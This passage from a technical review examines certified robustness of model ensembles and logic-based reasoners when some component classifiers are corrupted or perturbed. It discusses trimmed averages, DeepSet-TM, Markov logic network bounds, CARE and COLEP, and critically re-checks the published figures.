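| 13 models at 0.95, 12 at 0.45 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When the models have low confidence, the plain average is fragile, because one corrupted model can output a far higher confidence than any uncorrupted one. The vote doesn't have this problem, but it fails when a high-confidence majority is only one model larger than a low-confidence minority. In both cases, the trimmed average does as well as the better of the other two methods.

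### When is a trimmed average close enough?

With more than two classes, Dhasade and colleagues start from the established result in robust statistics that a trimmed average stays close to the plain average of the honest outputs. They give an example showing that the decision can still change. The example works for a range of values. In one case, three models output the following probabilities for three classes.

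| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| True average | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| A nearly correct estimate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The estimate is off by 0.01 in two places, which is enough to change the decision from class 1 to class 2. Even an arbitrarily small error can flip the decision if the two leading classes are close enough.

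Theorem 1 of their paper therefore compares the possible error with the margin. Write h̄(x) for the plain average of all n models' uncorrupted outputs on input x, and ŷ for the class with the highest value in that average. The models' disagreement, σₓ, is the standard deviation of the n probabilities for a class, taken for whichever class has the largest. If ψ is the trimmed-average reasoner, and ties for the highest value in h̄(x) practically never occur, then

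$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell^{\text{adv}}_{\psi}(x,\hat y)\right]\ \le\ \Pr\left[\text{margin}\big(\bar h(x)\big)<\frac{2\,\sigma_x\left(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt{f}\right)}{\sqrt{n-f}}\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

The loss ℓ^adv is the worst-case loss defined earlier, with ŷ in place of the correct answer. The left side is the share of inputs on which some attack could make the trimmed average disagree with the plain average of the uncorrupted outputs. The right side is the share of inputs on which the margin is too small compared with the disagreement. κ measures how much error can remain after trimming, and it grows quickly as 2f approaches n.

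The proof bounds the error in two steps. The trimmed average differs from the honest models' average by at most √(κn/(n−f)) σₓ, and the honest models' average differs from the average of all n uncorrupted outputs by at most √(f/(n−f)) σₓ. The factor of 2 arises because the leading class keeps the highest score if each class's score changes by less than half the margin.

The table below gives the formula's margins for 17 models. The fourth column converts them to probabilities for models that agree closely (σₓ = 0.05). The last column gives the margin that a plain average needs, 2f/n.

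| f | Attack ratio | Margin required by the theorem | The same at σₓ = 0.05 | Margin required by a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.8σₓ | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.9σₓ | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 24% | 5.6σₓ | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 35% | 11.4σₓ | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 47% | 59σₓ | 2.95 (impossible) | 0.94 |

At f = 8, trimming leaves only one of the 17 values for each class. No margin can be larger than 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing unless σₓ is below about 0.017. At f = 4, the theorem requires a smaller margin than the simple rule for plain averages does only when the models disagree little (σₓ below about 0.08).

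The theorem is also loose. In the two invented cases with 25 models, it guarantees safety against no corrupted models in one case and one in the other, but a direct calculation shows that the trimmed average survives five in both. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the guarantee depends on the attack ratio, the margin and the models' disagreement. An operator can't apply it directly during an attack, because σₓ and the margin come from the uncorrupted outputs.

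Dhasade and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the error rate under attack by adding the theorem's bound to the share of inputs that the plain average gets wrong without an attack. If the bound is 15% and that share is 20%, no attack within the threat model can push the error rate above 35%.

### A trained reasoner

The reasoner that Dhasade and colleagues trained is a neural network with a design called DeepSet. One small network processes each model's reply separately. The system then averages the results, which makes the order of the models irrelevant, and a second small network turns the average into probabilities for the final answer.

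During training, the procedure picks up to f models at random and replaces their outputs with random ones. It then adjusts these false outputs over 50 steps to maximize the reasoner's error. With 17 models, it repeats this for 300 random attack sets and trains the reasoner on the most damaging attack it finds. On CIFAR-10, this raised the training time from about one minute to 86 minutes. After training, the system replaces the plain average that sits between the two networks with a trimmed average. The finished reasoner is called DeepSet-TM.

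The tests covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG-News, a benchmark in which models sort news articles by topic. Dhasade and colleagues divided most of the training data unevenly among 17 parties, each with its own model, and kept 10% for training the reasoner. The six attacks differ in how much the attacker knows and in what the corrupted models report:

- In logit flipping, each corrupted model reverses and amplifies its own output.
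- Two versions of what the paper calls the strongest inverted attack put all the probability on the most likely wrong class. One version judges this from the corrupted model's own output and the other from the reasoner's.
- The loss maximization attack puts all the probability on the class that the reasoner considers least likely.
- The class prior attack chooses the class that least resembles the leading one.
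- An optimised attack adjusts the false replies step by step to cause an error, much as the training procedure does.

The table gives the lowest accuracy across the six attacks.

| Benchmark | Corrupted models out of 17 | Plain average | Trimmed average | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 35.8% | 38.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 52.1% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
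| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 39.2% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 3 | 65.3% | 65.4% | 81.9% |
| AG-News | 4 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

(For AG-News with three corrupted models, the paper prints 83.5% as the worst case for DeepSet-TM, but its own result for one of the attacks is 81.9%.)

Under attack, DeepSet-TM performed best on every benchmark, though its gain on CIFAR-100 was under five points. Without an attack, it was 79.6% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.0% for the plain average and 77.8% for the trimmed average. Its accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points when four models were corrupted instead of three.

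All of these accuracies are measured, not certified. The AG-News results are direct evidence that the tests missed successful attacks. With four corrupted models, DeepSet-TM was 83.2% accurate under the optimised attack and 77.5% accurate under the class prior attack. The optimised attack can choose any reply that the class prior attack would choose, so a perfect search would have lowered accuracy to 77.5% or less. Allowing up to three times as many search steps made no noticeable difference.

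DeepSet-TM also had the advantage of training against the same kind of optimised attack. Dhasade and colleagues left that attack out when they measured how much each part of the design contributes, because including it would have been unfair to versions without such training. On CIFAR-100, with the training data divided more unevenly, the lowest accuracy under the other five attacks was 30.8% for a plain DeepSet, 55.0% with trimming alone, 54.1% with adversarial training alone and 56.7% with both. Trimming alone provided most of the improvement on this benchmark, and it adds no computation to training. On CIFAR-10, each change alone added less than four points, and the two together added 11.

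A version of the trimmed-average theorem has been proved for DeepSet-TM. The margin it requires also depends on how much the two small networks can amplify a change in their inputs, which can be a great deal in trained networks. The accuracies in the table don't come from this theorem.

The measurements support the theorem's claim that disagreement matters. When the parties' training data are more alike, their models agree more. On CIFAR-100 with four corrupted models out of 17, the trimmed average's lowest accuracy rose from 32.5% with the most uneven division of the data to 44.9% and then 54.1% as the division became more even. DeepSet-TM's rose from 38.6% to 49.6% and 57.0%. At the same attack ratio, the similarity of the training data changed the lowest accuracy by about 20 points, more than the choice between these two reasoners did.

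## How is a logical reasoner certified when some of its inputs are attacked?

In a vote or an average of n models, each model's influence is limited to one vote or a weight of 1/n. In a logical reasoner, how much one model can change the final answer depends on the rules and on the other models' outputs. A certification proof must therefore account for how the attack affects the answer through the rules, as well as for the number of corrupted models.

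Yang and colleagues developed a method for Markov logic networks in their 2020 preprint. For a given attack set, it works in three steps:

1. Find the range of outputs that each attacked model could produce. For a limited perturbation, the smoothing bound gives this range. For a hijacked model, it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Fix every untouched model at its ordinary output, so that its range has zero width.
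3. Find the highest and lowest final probabilities that the reasoner could produce from any combination of outputs within those ranges. If both are on the same side of one half, the answer is certified.

The first two steps are easy once the smoothed outputs are known. The third is difficult because a reasoner with many models can receive an enormous number of input combinations.

### How the reasoner computes a probability

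After the system fills in its rules for a particular image, a Markov logic network becomes a factor graph. This is a set of true-or-false variables together with weighted statements about them, called factors. Each sensing model i has a variable xᵢ, which equals 1 if its statement (such as "there is an octagon") is true and 0 if it is false. The model's output pᵢ enters the graph as a weight on that variable:

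$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is the log-odds of pᵢ, which is zero when pᵢ = 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Each rule H has a weight w_H and a function f_H that equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it is broken.

A "world" is one assignment of true or false to every variable. The reasoner scores each world by adding up its weights and taking the exponential. To find the probability that a statement v is true, it computes two sums, known as partition functions:

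$$Z_1=\sum_{\text{worlds with } v \text{ true}}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_H w_H f_H\Big),\qquad Z_2=\sum_{\text{all worlds}}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_H w_H f_H\Big)$$

The final probability is Z₁/Z₂. The log-odds weights make this ratio equal the sensing model's own output when there are no rules, so any difference between the two comes from the rules.

### One rule and two models

Suppose a stop-sign model outputs 0.1 and an octagon detector outputs 0.05 for an image with no stop sign. The only rule is "a stop sign is an octagon", with weight 3. There are four possible worlds.

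| Stop sign? | Octagon? | Rule holds? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 20.09 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.06 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.11 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.12 |

The last two scores add up to Z₁ = 0.23 and all four to Z₂ = 21.37, so the final probability of a stop sign is about 0.01. Suppose an attacker can raise the stop-sign output to 0.8 and the octagon output to 0.7. Under the smoothing bound, these changes require perturbations of about 2.1σ and 2.2σ.

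| Models attacked | Stop-sign output | Octagon output | Final probability of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Octagon detector | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Stop-sign model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Without the rule, an attack on the stop-sign model alone would succeed. With it, the answer "no stop sign" is certified against an attack on either model, but not against an attack on both.

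The arithmetic also shows how much protection one rule can give. If p is the stop-sign output, q the octagon output and w the weight of the rule, the final odds of a stop sign are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\left[q+(1-q)e^{-w}\right]$$

With q = 0.05 and w = 3, the bracket is about 0.097, so the rule cuts the odds roughly tenfold. The answer changes once the stop-sign output exceeds 0.91. Giving the rule infinite weight raises that threshold only to 0.95, because the octagon detector assigns a 5% chance that an octagon is present. A hijacked stop-sign model that outputs 0.999 therefore defeats the rule at any weight. The designer could cap every output at 0.9 before it reaches the reasoner. In this example, the hijacked model could then push the final probability no higher than 0.47.

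### Hiding a sign from three models

To hide a real stop sign, the attacker has to lower outputs instead of raising them. The octagon rule does not help here, so we add the word detector and the "STOP" rule from the earlier three-model pipeline, which also has weight 3. The clean outputs are 0.9 for the stop-sign model, 0.95 for the octagon detector and 0.9 for the word detector. The attacker can lower any attacked model's output to 0.2.

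| Models attacked | Final probability of a stop sign | Answer safe? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | Yes |
| Octagon detector | 0.94 | Yes |
| Word detector | 0.91 | Yes |
| Stop-sign model | 0.62 | Yes |
| Octagon and word detectors | 0.73 | Yes |
| Stop-sign model and octagon detector | 0.29 | No |
| Stop-sign model and word detector | 0.23 | No |
| All three | 0.07 | No |

This system is certified against an attack on any one model but not against attacks on every pair of models, because for two of the three pairs, attacking both models is enough to hide the sign.

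Under strict logic, detecting the word "STOP" would always prove there was a stop sign. Weighted rules allow for mistakes by the word detector, so an attacker can succeed without fooling it. The attacker can instead lower the stop-sign and octagon outputs, which creates enough evidence against a stop sign to outweigh the word.

### Why exact certification is hard

These examples have only four or eight worlds. Each extra variable doubles the number, so a network with 25 variables has about 33.6 million. A computer can add up that many scores directly, but larger networks need a faster method. Nobody knows one that works for every network, and there may not be one, because computing Z₁/Z₂ for an arbitrary Markov logic network is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula.

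Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing the probability. Suppose that someone had a fast checker, which could tell whether a small change in a weight moves the final probability by δ or more. They could use it to calculate the probability itself. They would first add an adjustable weight β to every world in which v is true. If Z₀ is the total score of the worlds in which v is false, the final probability becomes

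$$\frac{e^{\beta}Z_1}{Z_0+e^{\beta}Z_1}$$

As β increases, this follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is steepest where e^β equals Z₀/Z₁. Querying the checker with different values of δ shows how steep the curve is at a given β, and repeating this for different β locates the steepest point. The value of β there gives Z₀/Z₁, and the original probability is 1/(1 + Z₀/Z₁).

The proof changes only one weight, so the problem can be hard even when the attacker controls a single model. This result is for Markov logic networks in general, though, and the problem is easy for many particular networks. Exact methods are fast when the links between variables nearly form a tree, and a designer can choose rules that keep the links close to that shape.

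Yang and colleagues therefore assume an exact inference oracle, a procedure that returns Z₁ and Z₂ for any set of inputs. The certificates of a system that only approximates these sums would be valid only if someone also bounded the approximation error.

### Separating the two sums

Even with an oracle, the attacker's best combination of outputs is not obvious, because raising one model's output increases both Z₁ and Z₂, so their ratio may go up or down. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the two sums separately.

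Let tᵢ be the change that the attacker makes to the log-odds of model i. In the two-model example, raising the stop-sign output from 0.1 to 0.8 is a change of 3.58. The aim is to find the highest value of ln Z₁(t) − ln Z₂(t) over all allowed changes. The proof gives each sum its own copy of the changes, t for Z₁ and t′ for Z₂, and adds a term λᵢ(tᵢ − tᵢ′) for each model. The number λᵢ is called a Lagrange multiplier. When the two copies are equal, the extra terms are zero and nothing has changed. Letting the copies differ gives the maximum more freedom, so it can only stay the same or increase. For any choice of multipliers,

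$$\ln\frac{Z_1(t)}{Z_2(t)}\ \le\ \max_{t}\Big[\ln Z_1(t)+\sum_i\lambda_i t_i\Big]-\min_{t'}\Big[\ln Z_2(t')+\sum_i\lambda_i t'_i\Big]$$

Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives a lower bound.

In any world, model i contributes (xᵢ + λᵢ)tᵢ to the exponent, where xᵢ is 0 or 1. As tᵢ rises, this contribution never falls if λᵢ ≥ 0 and never rises if λᵢ ≤ −1. In both cases, the extremes lie at the ends of the model's range, so each bracket can be maximized or minimized with one call to the oracle. The preprint's main text applies the multipliers to changes in probability, but they must apply to changes in log-odds, which the proof of this step uses.

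The algorithm tries many sets of multipliers and keeps the lowest upper bound. Yang and colleagues searched by grid or at random, using only values of at least 0 or at most −1. Within those regions, the best value for each model is 0 or −1, because values further out add a penalty proportional to the width of the model's range. Twenty-five attacked models still leave about 33.6 million combinations of 0 and −1, but every combination gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

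This makes the bound looser. Suppose that the attacker in the two-model example can move the stop-sign output anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and the octagon output anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The attacker can raise the final probability to at most 0.33, so the answer is safe. But the best bound from these multipliers is 0.67, which is too high for a certificate. It evaluates Z₁ as if the octagon detector output 0.3 and Z₂ as if the same detector output 0, which cannot both be true. Models that are not attacked cause no such error, because their outputs are fixed and therefore the same in Z₁ and Z₂.

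### Small attack sets have an exact solution

When the attacker controls only a few models, the multipliers are unnecessary. Each attacked model's odds appear in Z₁ and Z₂ only to the first power, so if everything else is fixed, the ratio Z₁/Z₂ moves in one direction as those odds rise. The highest and lowest final probabilities therefore occur where each attacked model is at one end of its range. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property for a related kind of reasoner.

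With f attacked models, there are 2^f combinations of endpoints to check, and the oracle must compute both sums for each one. With two attacked models there are four combinations, and checking them would give the exact answer of 0.33 in the example above. With five there are 32, and with all 25 there are 33.6 million. Exact certification is therefore much easier at an attack ratio of 20% than at 100%, provided that the attack set is known and the oracle is fast.

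### Tree-shaped Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is another way to combine the models' outputs. Instead of weighted rules, it has a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of the variables it depends on. Yang and colleagues study networks in the shape of a binary tree, in which sensing models supply the probabilities at the bottom and each higher variable depends on two below it. If y₁ and y₂ are the probabilities of those two, the probability of the higher variable is

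$$F(y_1,y_2)=\sum_{x_1,x_2\in\{0,1\}}P(1\,|\,x_1,x_2)\;y_1^{x_1}(1-y_1)^{1-x_1}\;y_2^{x_2}(1-y_2)^{1-x_2}$$

This is a straight line in y₁ when y₂ is fixed, and the reverse. The extremes therefore lie at the four corners of the allowed ranges. (The preprint also tests for a maximum or minimum inside the ranges, but a function of this form has only a saddle point there.)

Suppose that "stop sign" has a probability of 0.95 if both an octagon and the word "STOP" are present, 0.30 if only one is, and 0.02 if neither is. With both detectors at 0.9, the final probability is 0.82. An attacker who can lower one detector to 0.5 can reduce the final probability to 0.58. Lowering both to 0.5 reduces it to 0.39, which changes the answer.

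To certify a larger tree, the method works upwards, using the range found for each variable as an input to the next level. The resulting bounds are tight, meaning that some allowed combination of outputs reaches each one. They are tight because the two branches below any variable have no sensing models in common, so the worst cases in both branches can always occur together.

The same independence makes it possible to find the worst attack set without listing every set, although Yang and colleagues do not do this. For each variable, one could record the lowest and highest probabilities an attacker could reach for each possible number of attacked models below it. One could then compute these bounds for each higher variable by finding the attacker's best split of the attacked models between its two branches. This would certify a tree against every attack set of size f at once. But few perception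 systems fit such a tree, because one detector often supports several conclusions. An octagon detector, for example, provides evidence about every type of sign.

### Sampling error and computing time with 25 models

In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues divide the allowed sampling error, ζ = 0.001, among the n models, giving each one

$$\zeta_0=1-(1-\zeta)^{1/n}$$

With 25 models, this is 0.004002%. The paper calls the formula a union bound, but it is the rule for independent errors. A true union bound gives each model ζ/n, or 0.004%, and holds even when the errors are related, as they may be if every model receives the same noisy copies. The two figures are so close that the choice hardly matters in practice.

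Dividing the error allowance makes each range only slightly wider. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, an average estimated from 100,000 noisy copies is within about 0.006 of the true value at an error probability of 0.1%, and within about 0.007 at 0.004%. Untouched models also need an allowance because the reasoner uses their smoothed outputs, so their ranges are very narrow rather than zero-width.

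Checking more attack sets does not require dividing the allowance further. If all 25 estimates are correct, every certificate based on them is also correct, whether the operator checks one attack set or all 53,130 sets of five.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since repeating the 5.39-second certification for every set of five would take about 80 hours per image. If the system reuses the noise samples, the reasoner takes most of the remaining time. Checking every combination of endpoints for every set of five takes 1.7 million oracle calls, or about half an hour at a millisecond per call.

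Checking larger sets can also save work. If the answer survives an attack on a particular set of ten models, it survives an attack on each of the 252 sets of five within that set. An operator could therefore start with large sets and divide only those that fail the check.

### What the rules added on road signs

The 2022 paper tested the method on 3,888 images of German road signs, with every model under attack. Each rule either linked a sign to its attributes, such as "a stop sign has an octagonal border", or stated that two attributes of the same type, such as two shapes, cannot both be present. The table shows certified accuracy first for a single smoothed classifier, then for the pipeline.

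| Noise level, σ | Perturbation of 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% → 96.0% | 87.1% → 89.0% | 0% → 73.2% | 0% → 24.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.6% → 93.4% | 88.4% → 91.0% | 71.6% → 74.0% | 0% → 49.2% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% → 89.3% | 80.2% → 85.4% | 73.2% → 75.5% | 61.7% → 62.5% |

Wherever the single classifier had any certificates, the pipeline gained between 0.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to about 31 images.

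Yang and colleagues give more weight to the three settings in which the single classifier scored zero, arguing that they show the benefit of rules when an operator underestimates the attacker. They acknowledge that the zeros have a statistical cause. Even a model that gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies gets a certificate only up to about 3.8σ, and the perturbation in these settings is at least 4σ.

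However, the same limit should apply to the sensing models. Beyond it, each model's range includes both "yes" and "no", so the attacker could make all 25 models agree on a different sign. That false answer would break no rules, so the rules would provide no basis for rejecting it. Rules alone are therefore unlikely to explain the scores of 73.2%, 49.2% and 24.2%. The pipeline may have estimated its sensing models' outputs in a way that avoided the limit, in which case the estimates explain much of the gain.

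The test on financial news assumed a maximum change in each model's output. Three language models extracted a share price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. The rules required these values to be consistent with one another and with the previous day's price. When the attack lowered the models' confidence by up to 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. When it lowered confidence by up to 0.9, certified accuracy was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without them.

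According to the preprint, this attack lowered only the confidence of each model's leading answer and did not change the confidence of the wrong answers. An attacker who could also raise the confidence of a wrong answer would be stronger. The preprint reports 91.3% accuracy without rules or an attack, but 99.7% certified accuracy without rules at a change of 0.1. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the same test, so the two figures must have been measured on different bases, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

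### Certificates for one perturbation that all models see

The method of Yang and colleagues takes the worst case for each attacked model separately, which is pessimistic when all the models receive the same image. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by smoothing the whole pipeline. It adds noise to the image, runs every model and the reasoner, records the final label and repeats the process. The ordinary smoothing certificate then applies to the most common label, as if the pipeline were a single classifier.

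Smoothing makes no assumptions about what happens inside the pipeline, so the certificate remains valid even if the reasoner is approximate. CARE replaces exact inference with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that passes information along the links between related statements. This allows the system to be much larger. For AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, the system had 163 variables and 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is furry". Exact inference by listing worlds would mean going through about 10⁴⁹ of them.

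On 500 of these photographs, CARE reached a certified accuracy of 61.8% for perturbations up to L2 size 2.0, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method. Much of this advantage was present before any attack. At the same noise level, CARE classified 87.0% of the photographs correctly and the earlier method 54.0%. The rules seem to help mainly by recovering the right answer from noisy images. A single network trained on the same extra labels, but without the rules, reached only 34.0% at size 2.0, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. On road signs, where accuracy was already high, certified accuracy at size 0.4 rose only from 83.3% to 84.4%.

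In *COLEP*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) certify a set of labels instead of a single answer. Their system is a conformal predictor, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It feeds the models' outputs into a probabilistic circuit, a reasoner that performs exact inference in a single pass. It then uses bounds on those outputs to derive a lower limit on how often the set still contains the correct label when an attacker perturbs the image. Kang and colleagues report higher certified rates with the reasoner than without it, including on road signs.

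The verifier of Manginas and colleagues also converts rules into a circuit that uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications. The conversion can be slow, but it is done only once. The neural networks and the circuit then form one calculation, and existing verification software can track the range of every intermediate value from the image to the final probability. This gives a guarantee without noise samples. The ranges are wider than necessary because the software treats related quantities as independent.

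Manginas and colleagues compared their method with an exact calculation of the reasoner's bounds, using a system that adds handwritten digits. With two digits, both methods certified 90.6% of cases. With five, their method certified 76.7% and the exact calculation 78.3%. When the allowed change to each pixel was ten times larger, the exact calculation did not certify any five-digit cases in 72 hours.

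They also tested a driving system with two networks. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules required the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to either brake or accelerate, but not both. Certification took about 0.09 seconds per image. The guarantee held for 96.8% of test images when each pixel value could change by 0.00001, for 82.6% at 0.0001 and for none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

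This guarantee covers only whether the two networks' outputs obey the rules. Incorrect outputs can also obey them. If an attack made one network miss a red light and the other output "accelerate", the two outputs would satisfy every rule.

| Method | What it bounds | Assumption about the reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | The final probability, from separate ranges for each model | Exact inference |
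| Zhang and colleagues | How far the image can change before the final label does | None |
| Kang and colleagues | How often a set of labels contains the correct one | Rules that fit a probabilistic circuit |
| Manginas and colleagues | The final probability, such as the chance that all rules hold | Rules that convert to an arithmetic circuit |

All four were tested with a perturbation that reaches every model, so none of these results covers an attack on only a stated share of the models. Methods that compute a range for each model's output can be adapted to that case by holding the unattacked models' outputs constant, as in the three-step procedure.

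CARE never computes those ranges, so it needs a different change. The system would have to give each model its own copy of the image with independent noise. The smoothing certificate would then apply to the combined L2 size of the changes to all the copies. If an attacker changes f copies by up to C each, the combined size is at most C√f. A certificate for a combined size of 2.0 would therefore cover every possible set of five attacked models, as long as each change is no larger than 0.89. This would take one calculation instead of 53,130, but the published accuracies would not apply, because Zhang and colleagues certified changes to a single image shared by all the models.

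## How fast do measured guarantees fall as the attacked share grows?

Yang and colleagues varied the attack ratio in only one experiment, on a system that identifies primates in photographs. The results first appeared in their 2020 preprint. Certified scores fell steeply as the ratio rose. It is harder to tell how much the rules helped, because the scoring has several problems.

### Twenty-five models and 57 rules

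The dataset, PrimateNet, is a part of ImageNet covering 18 kinds of primate, such as gorillas, siamangs and squirrel monkeys. Yang and colleagues added seven broader groups: greater apes, lesser apes, apes, lemurs, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and monkeys. Each of the 25 classes has its own sensing model, which gives the probability that a photograph shows a member of that class. Each model is a pretrained ResNet18 network with two extra layers. For each kind of primate, the researchers used 1,000 noisy images for training and kept 300 for testing.

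The reasoner is a Markov logic network with hierarchy rules, which place a class inside a group ("a gorilla is a greater ape"), and exclusion rules, which make two classes mutually exclusive ("nothing is both a greater ape and a lesser ape"). In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report 22 hierarchy rules and 35 exclusion rules. These totals are consistent with a family tree in which one hierarchy rule links each class to the group directly above it and one exclusion rule separates each pair of classes on the same branch.

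Suppose an attacker makes the siamang model respond strongly to a photograph of a gorilla. Siamangs are lesser apes, so if the other models still detect a gorilla and a greater ape, the answer "siamang" breaks the rules and the reasoner lowers its probability. The rules help less if the attacker makes the gorilla model fail completely, because orangutans and chimpanzees are also greater apes.

### The measured curves

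The attacker perturbs the inputs of 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the models. Each perturbation has an L2 norm of σ or about 2σ, where σ is the noise level. The certificate takes the worst case over the attacked models' output ranges, as in the three-step procedure for logical reasoners. The paper's score, certified robustness, is the percentage of yes-or-no answers that are both correct and certified.

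| Noise level, σ | Perturbation, C_I | 10% attacked | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 78.9 | 62.3 | 52.3 | 35.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 76.2 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 82.9 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 26.2 |

A stronger perturbation lowers the measured guarantee more when more models are under attack. At σ = 0.12, doubling the perturbation lowers it by about 10 points when 10% of the models are attacked and 26 points when half are. At σ = 0.50, the drops are 10 and 30 points.

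The reasoner's arithmetic may explain why the effects of perturbation size and attacked share compound. A smoothed model that outputs 0.9 for a true statement contributes log-odds of 2.20 in its favour. A perturbation of σ can lower the output to 0.61, which reduces the log-odds to 0.45, so the model still slightly favours the right answer. A perturbation of 2σ can lower the output to 0.24, which gives log-odds of −1.17, so the model counts against the right answer. If only two or three models turn against it, the other 22 can outweigh them, but 12 or 13 are much harder to outweigh.

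Under the stronger attack, too, much of the drop in score comes while the attacked share is small. At σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.25, the score drops by 17 points as the share rises from 10% to 20%, by 10 points from 20% to 30%, and by about 8 points for each further 10%. The measured score therefore falls fastest in the range that matters to an operator who expects only a few models to be attacked.

For a perturbation of a given size, the guarantee falls more slowly as the attacked share grows if more smoothing noise is used. At C_I = 0.25, raising σ from 0.12 to 0.25 adds 6 points to the guarantee when 10% of the models are attacked and 24 points when half are. Accuracy without an attack fell from 96.7% to 96.1%. On these figures, the extra noise helps protect against a larger attacked share than the operator expected, with little loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

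The paper gives the percentage of models attacked but not how they were chosen. Unless the scores cover the worst possible choice, an attacker who picks the models could do more damage than in the test. An attacker needs to change only two answers, "gorilla" and "orangutan", to make the system label a gorilla as an orangutan without breaking any of the 57 rules, because both animals are greater apes. Labeling it a siamang takes four changes, and labeling it a titi monkey takes six. Few sets of two or three models include both the gorilla and orangutan models, so if the test sampled only some of the possible sets, we can infer little from the scores at 10% about an attacker who targets that pair.

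### What always answering "no" would score

The scores appear to refer to separate yes-or-no answers, not to whole photographs. The formula for certified robustness counts such answers, and the published paper describes its comparison figures as averages over the 25 models. The pipeline's accuracy without an attack, 94.4% at σ = 0.50, also suggests this. That would be remarkable for naming the animal in a very noisy image, but it is less so for 25 yes-or-no questions, most of which have the answer "no".

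According to the family tree, three of the 25 statements are true for a photograph of an ape or a monkey, and two are true for a lemur. A gorilla, for example, is a gorilla, a greater ape and an ape. With equal numbers of test images for each of the 18 animals, an average of 2.9 statements are true per image. If the scores cover every model on every photograph, a system that always answered "no" would be right 88.4% of the time. No attack could change its answers, so its certified robustness would also be 88.4% at every attack ratio and every perturbation.

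Of the 24 scores in the table, only the first, 88.5%, reaches that level. The score gives most of its weight to the easy part of the task, so falling below that level doesn't make the pipeline worse than a system that never recognises a primate. A user who needs to know whether "gorilla" is safe from attack would want separate scores for true and false statements, which the paper does not report.

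An average over answers also doesn't show how errors are spread across photographs. The score of 88.5% at σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.12 means that about three answers in 25 are wrong or uncertified, and a score of 62.4% means that about nine are. If those are usually the answers that name the animal, the pipeline could have very few certificates that matter to a user. Certified accuracy on the road-sign test doesn't have this problem, because it requires a certificate for the correct sign.

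### Stable wrong answers

Yang and colleagues also report a certified ratio, which is the share of answers, right or wrong, that no allowed attack can change. A system that always gave the same wrong answer would score 100%. The certified ratio exceeds certified robustness by the share of answers that are certified but wrong.

| Models attacked (σ = 0.12, C_I = 0.12) | Certified ratio | Certified robustness | Certified but wrong |
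|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.5% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 4.1% |

The gap in the last column is larger than it should be. An attacker can choose to change nothing, so an answer that stays wrong under every allowed attack must also be wrong without an attack. At σ = 0.12, only 3.3% of the pipeline's answers were wrong without an attack, so the gap there should never exceed 3.3 points. The gap exceeds the limit for its noise level in 21 of the 24 settings. In the worst case, at σ = 0.25, the gap is 13.4 points and the limit is 3.9.

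Either the accuracy without an attack comes from a different set of answers, or some of the certificates are invalid. The first explanation seems more likely, but if it is right, readers can't treat the accuracy figures as the curves' values at an attack ratio of zero.

### A baseline that hardly changes

Yang and colleagues also report a baseline of smoothed models without rules. At σ = 0.12, this baseline scores 57.2% at an attack ratio of 10% and 57.1% at 50%. With the larger perturbation, it scores 23.4% at 10% and 22.7% at 50%. On these numbers, the rules add 31 points at 10% but only 5 at 50%.

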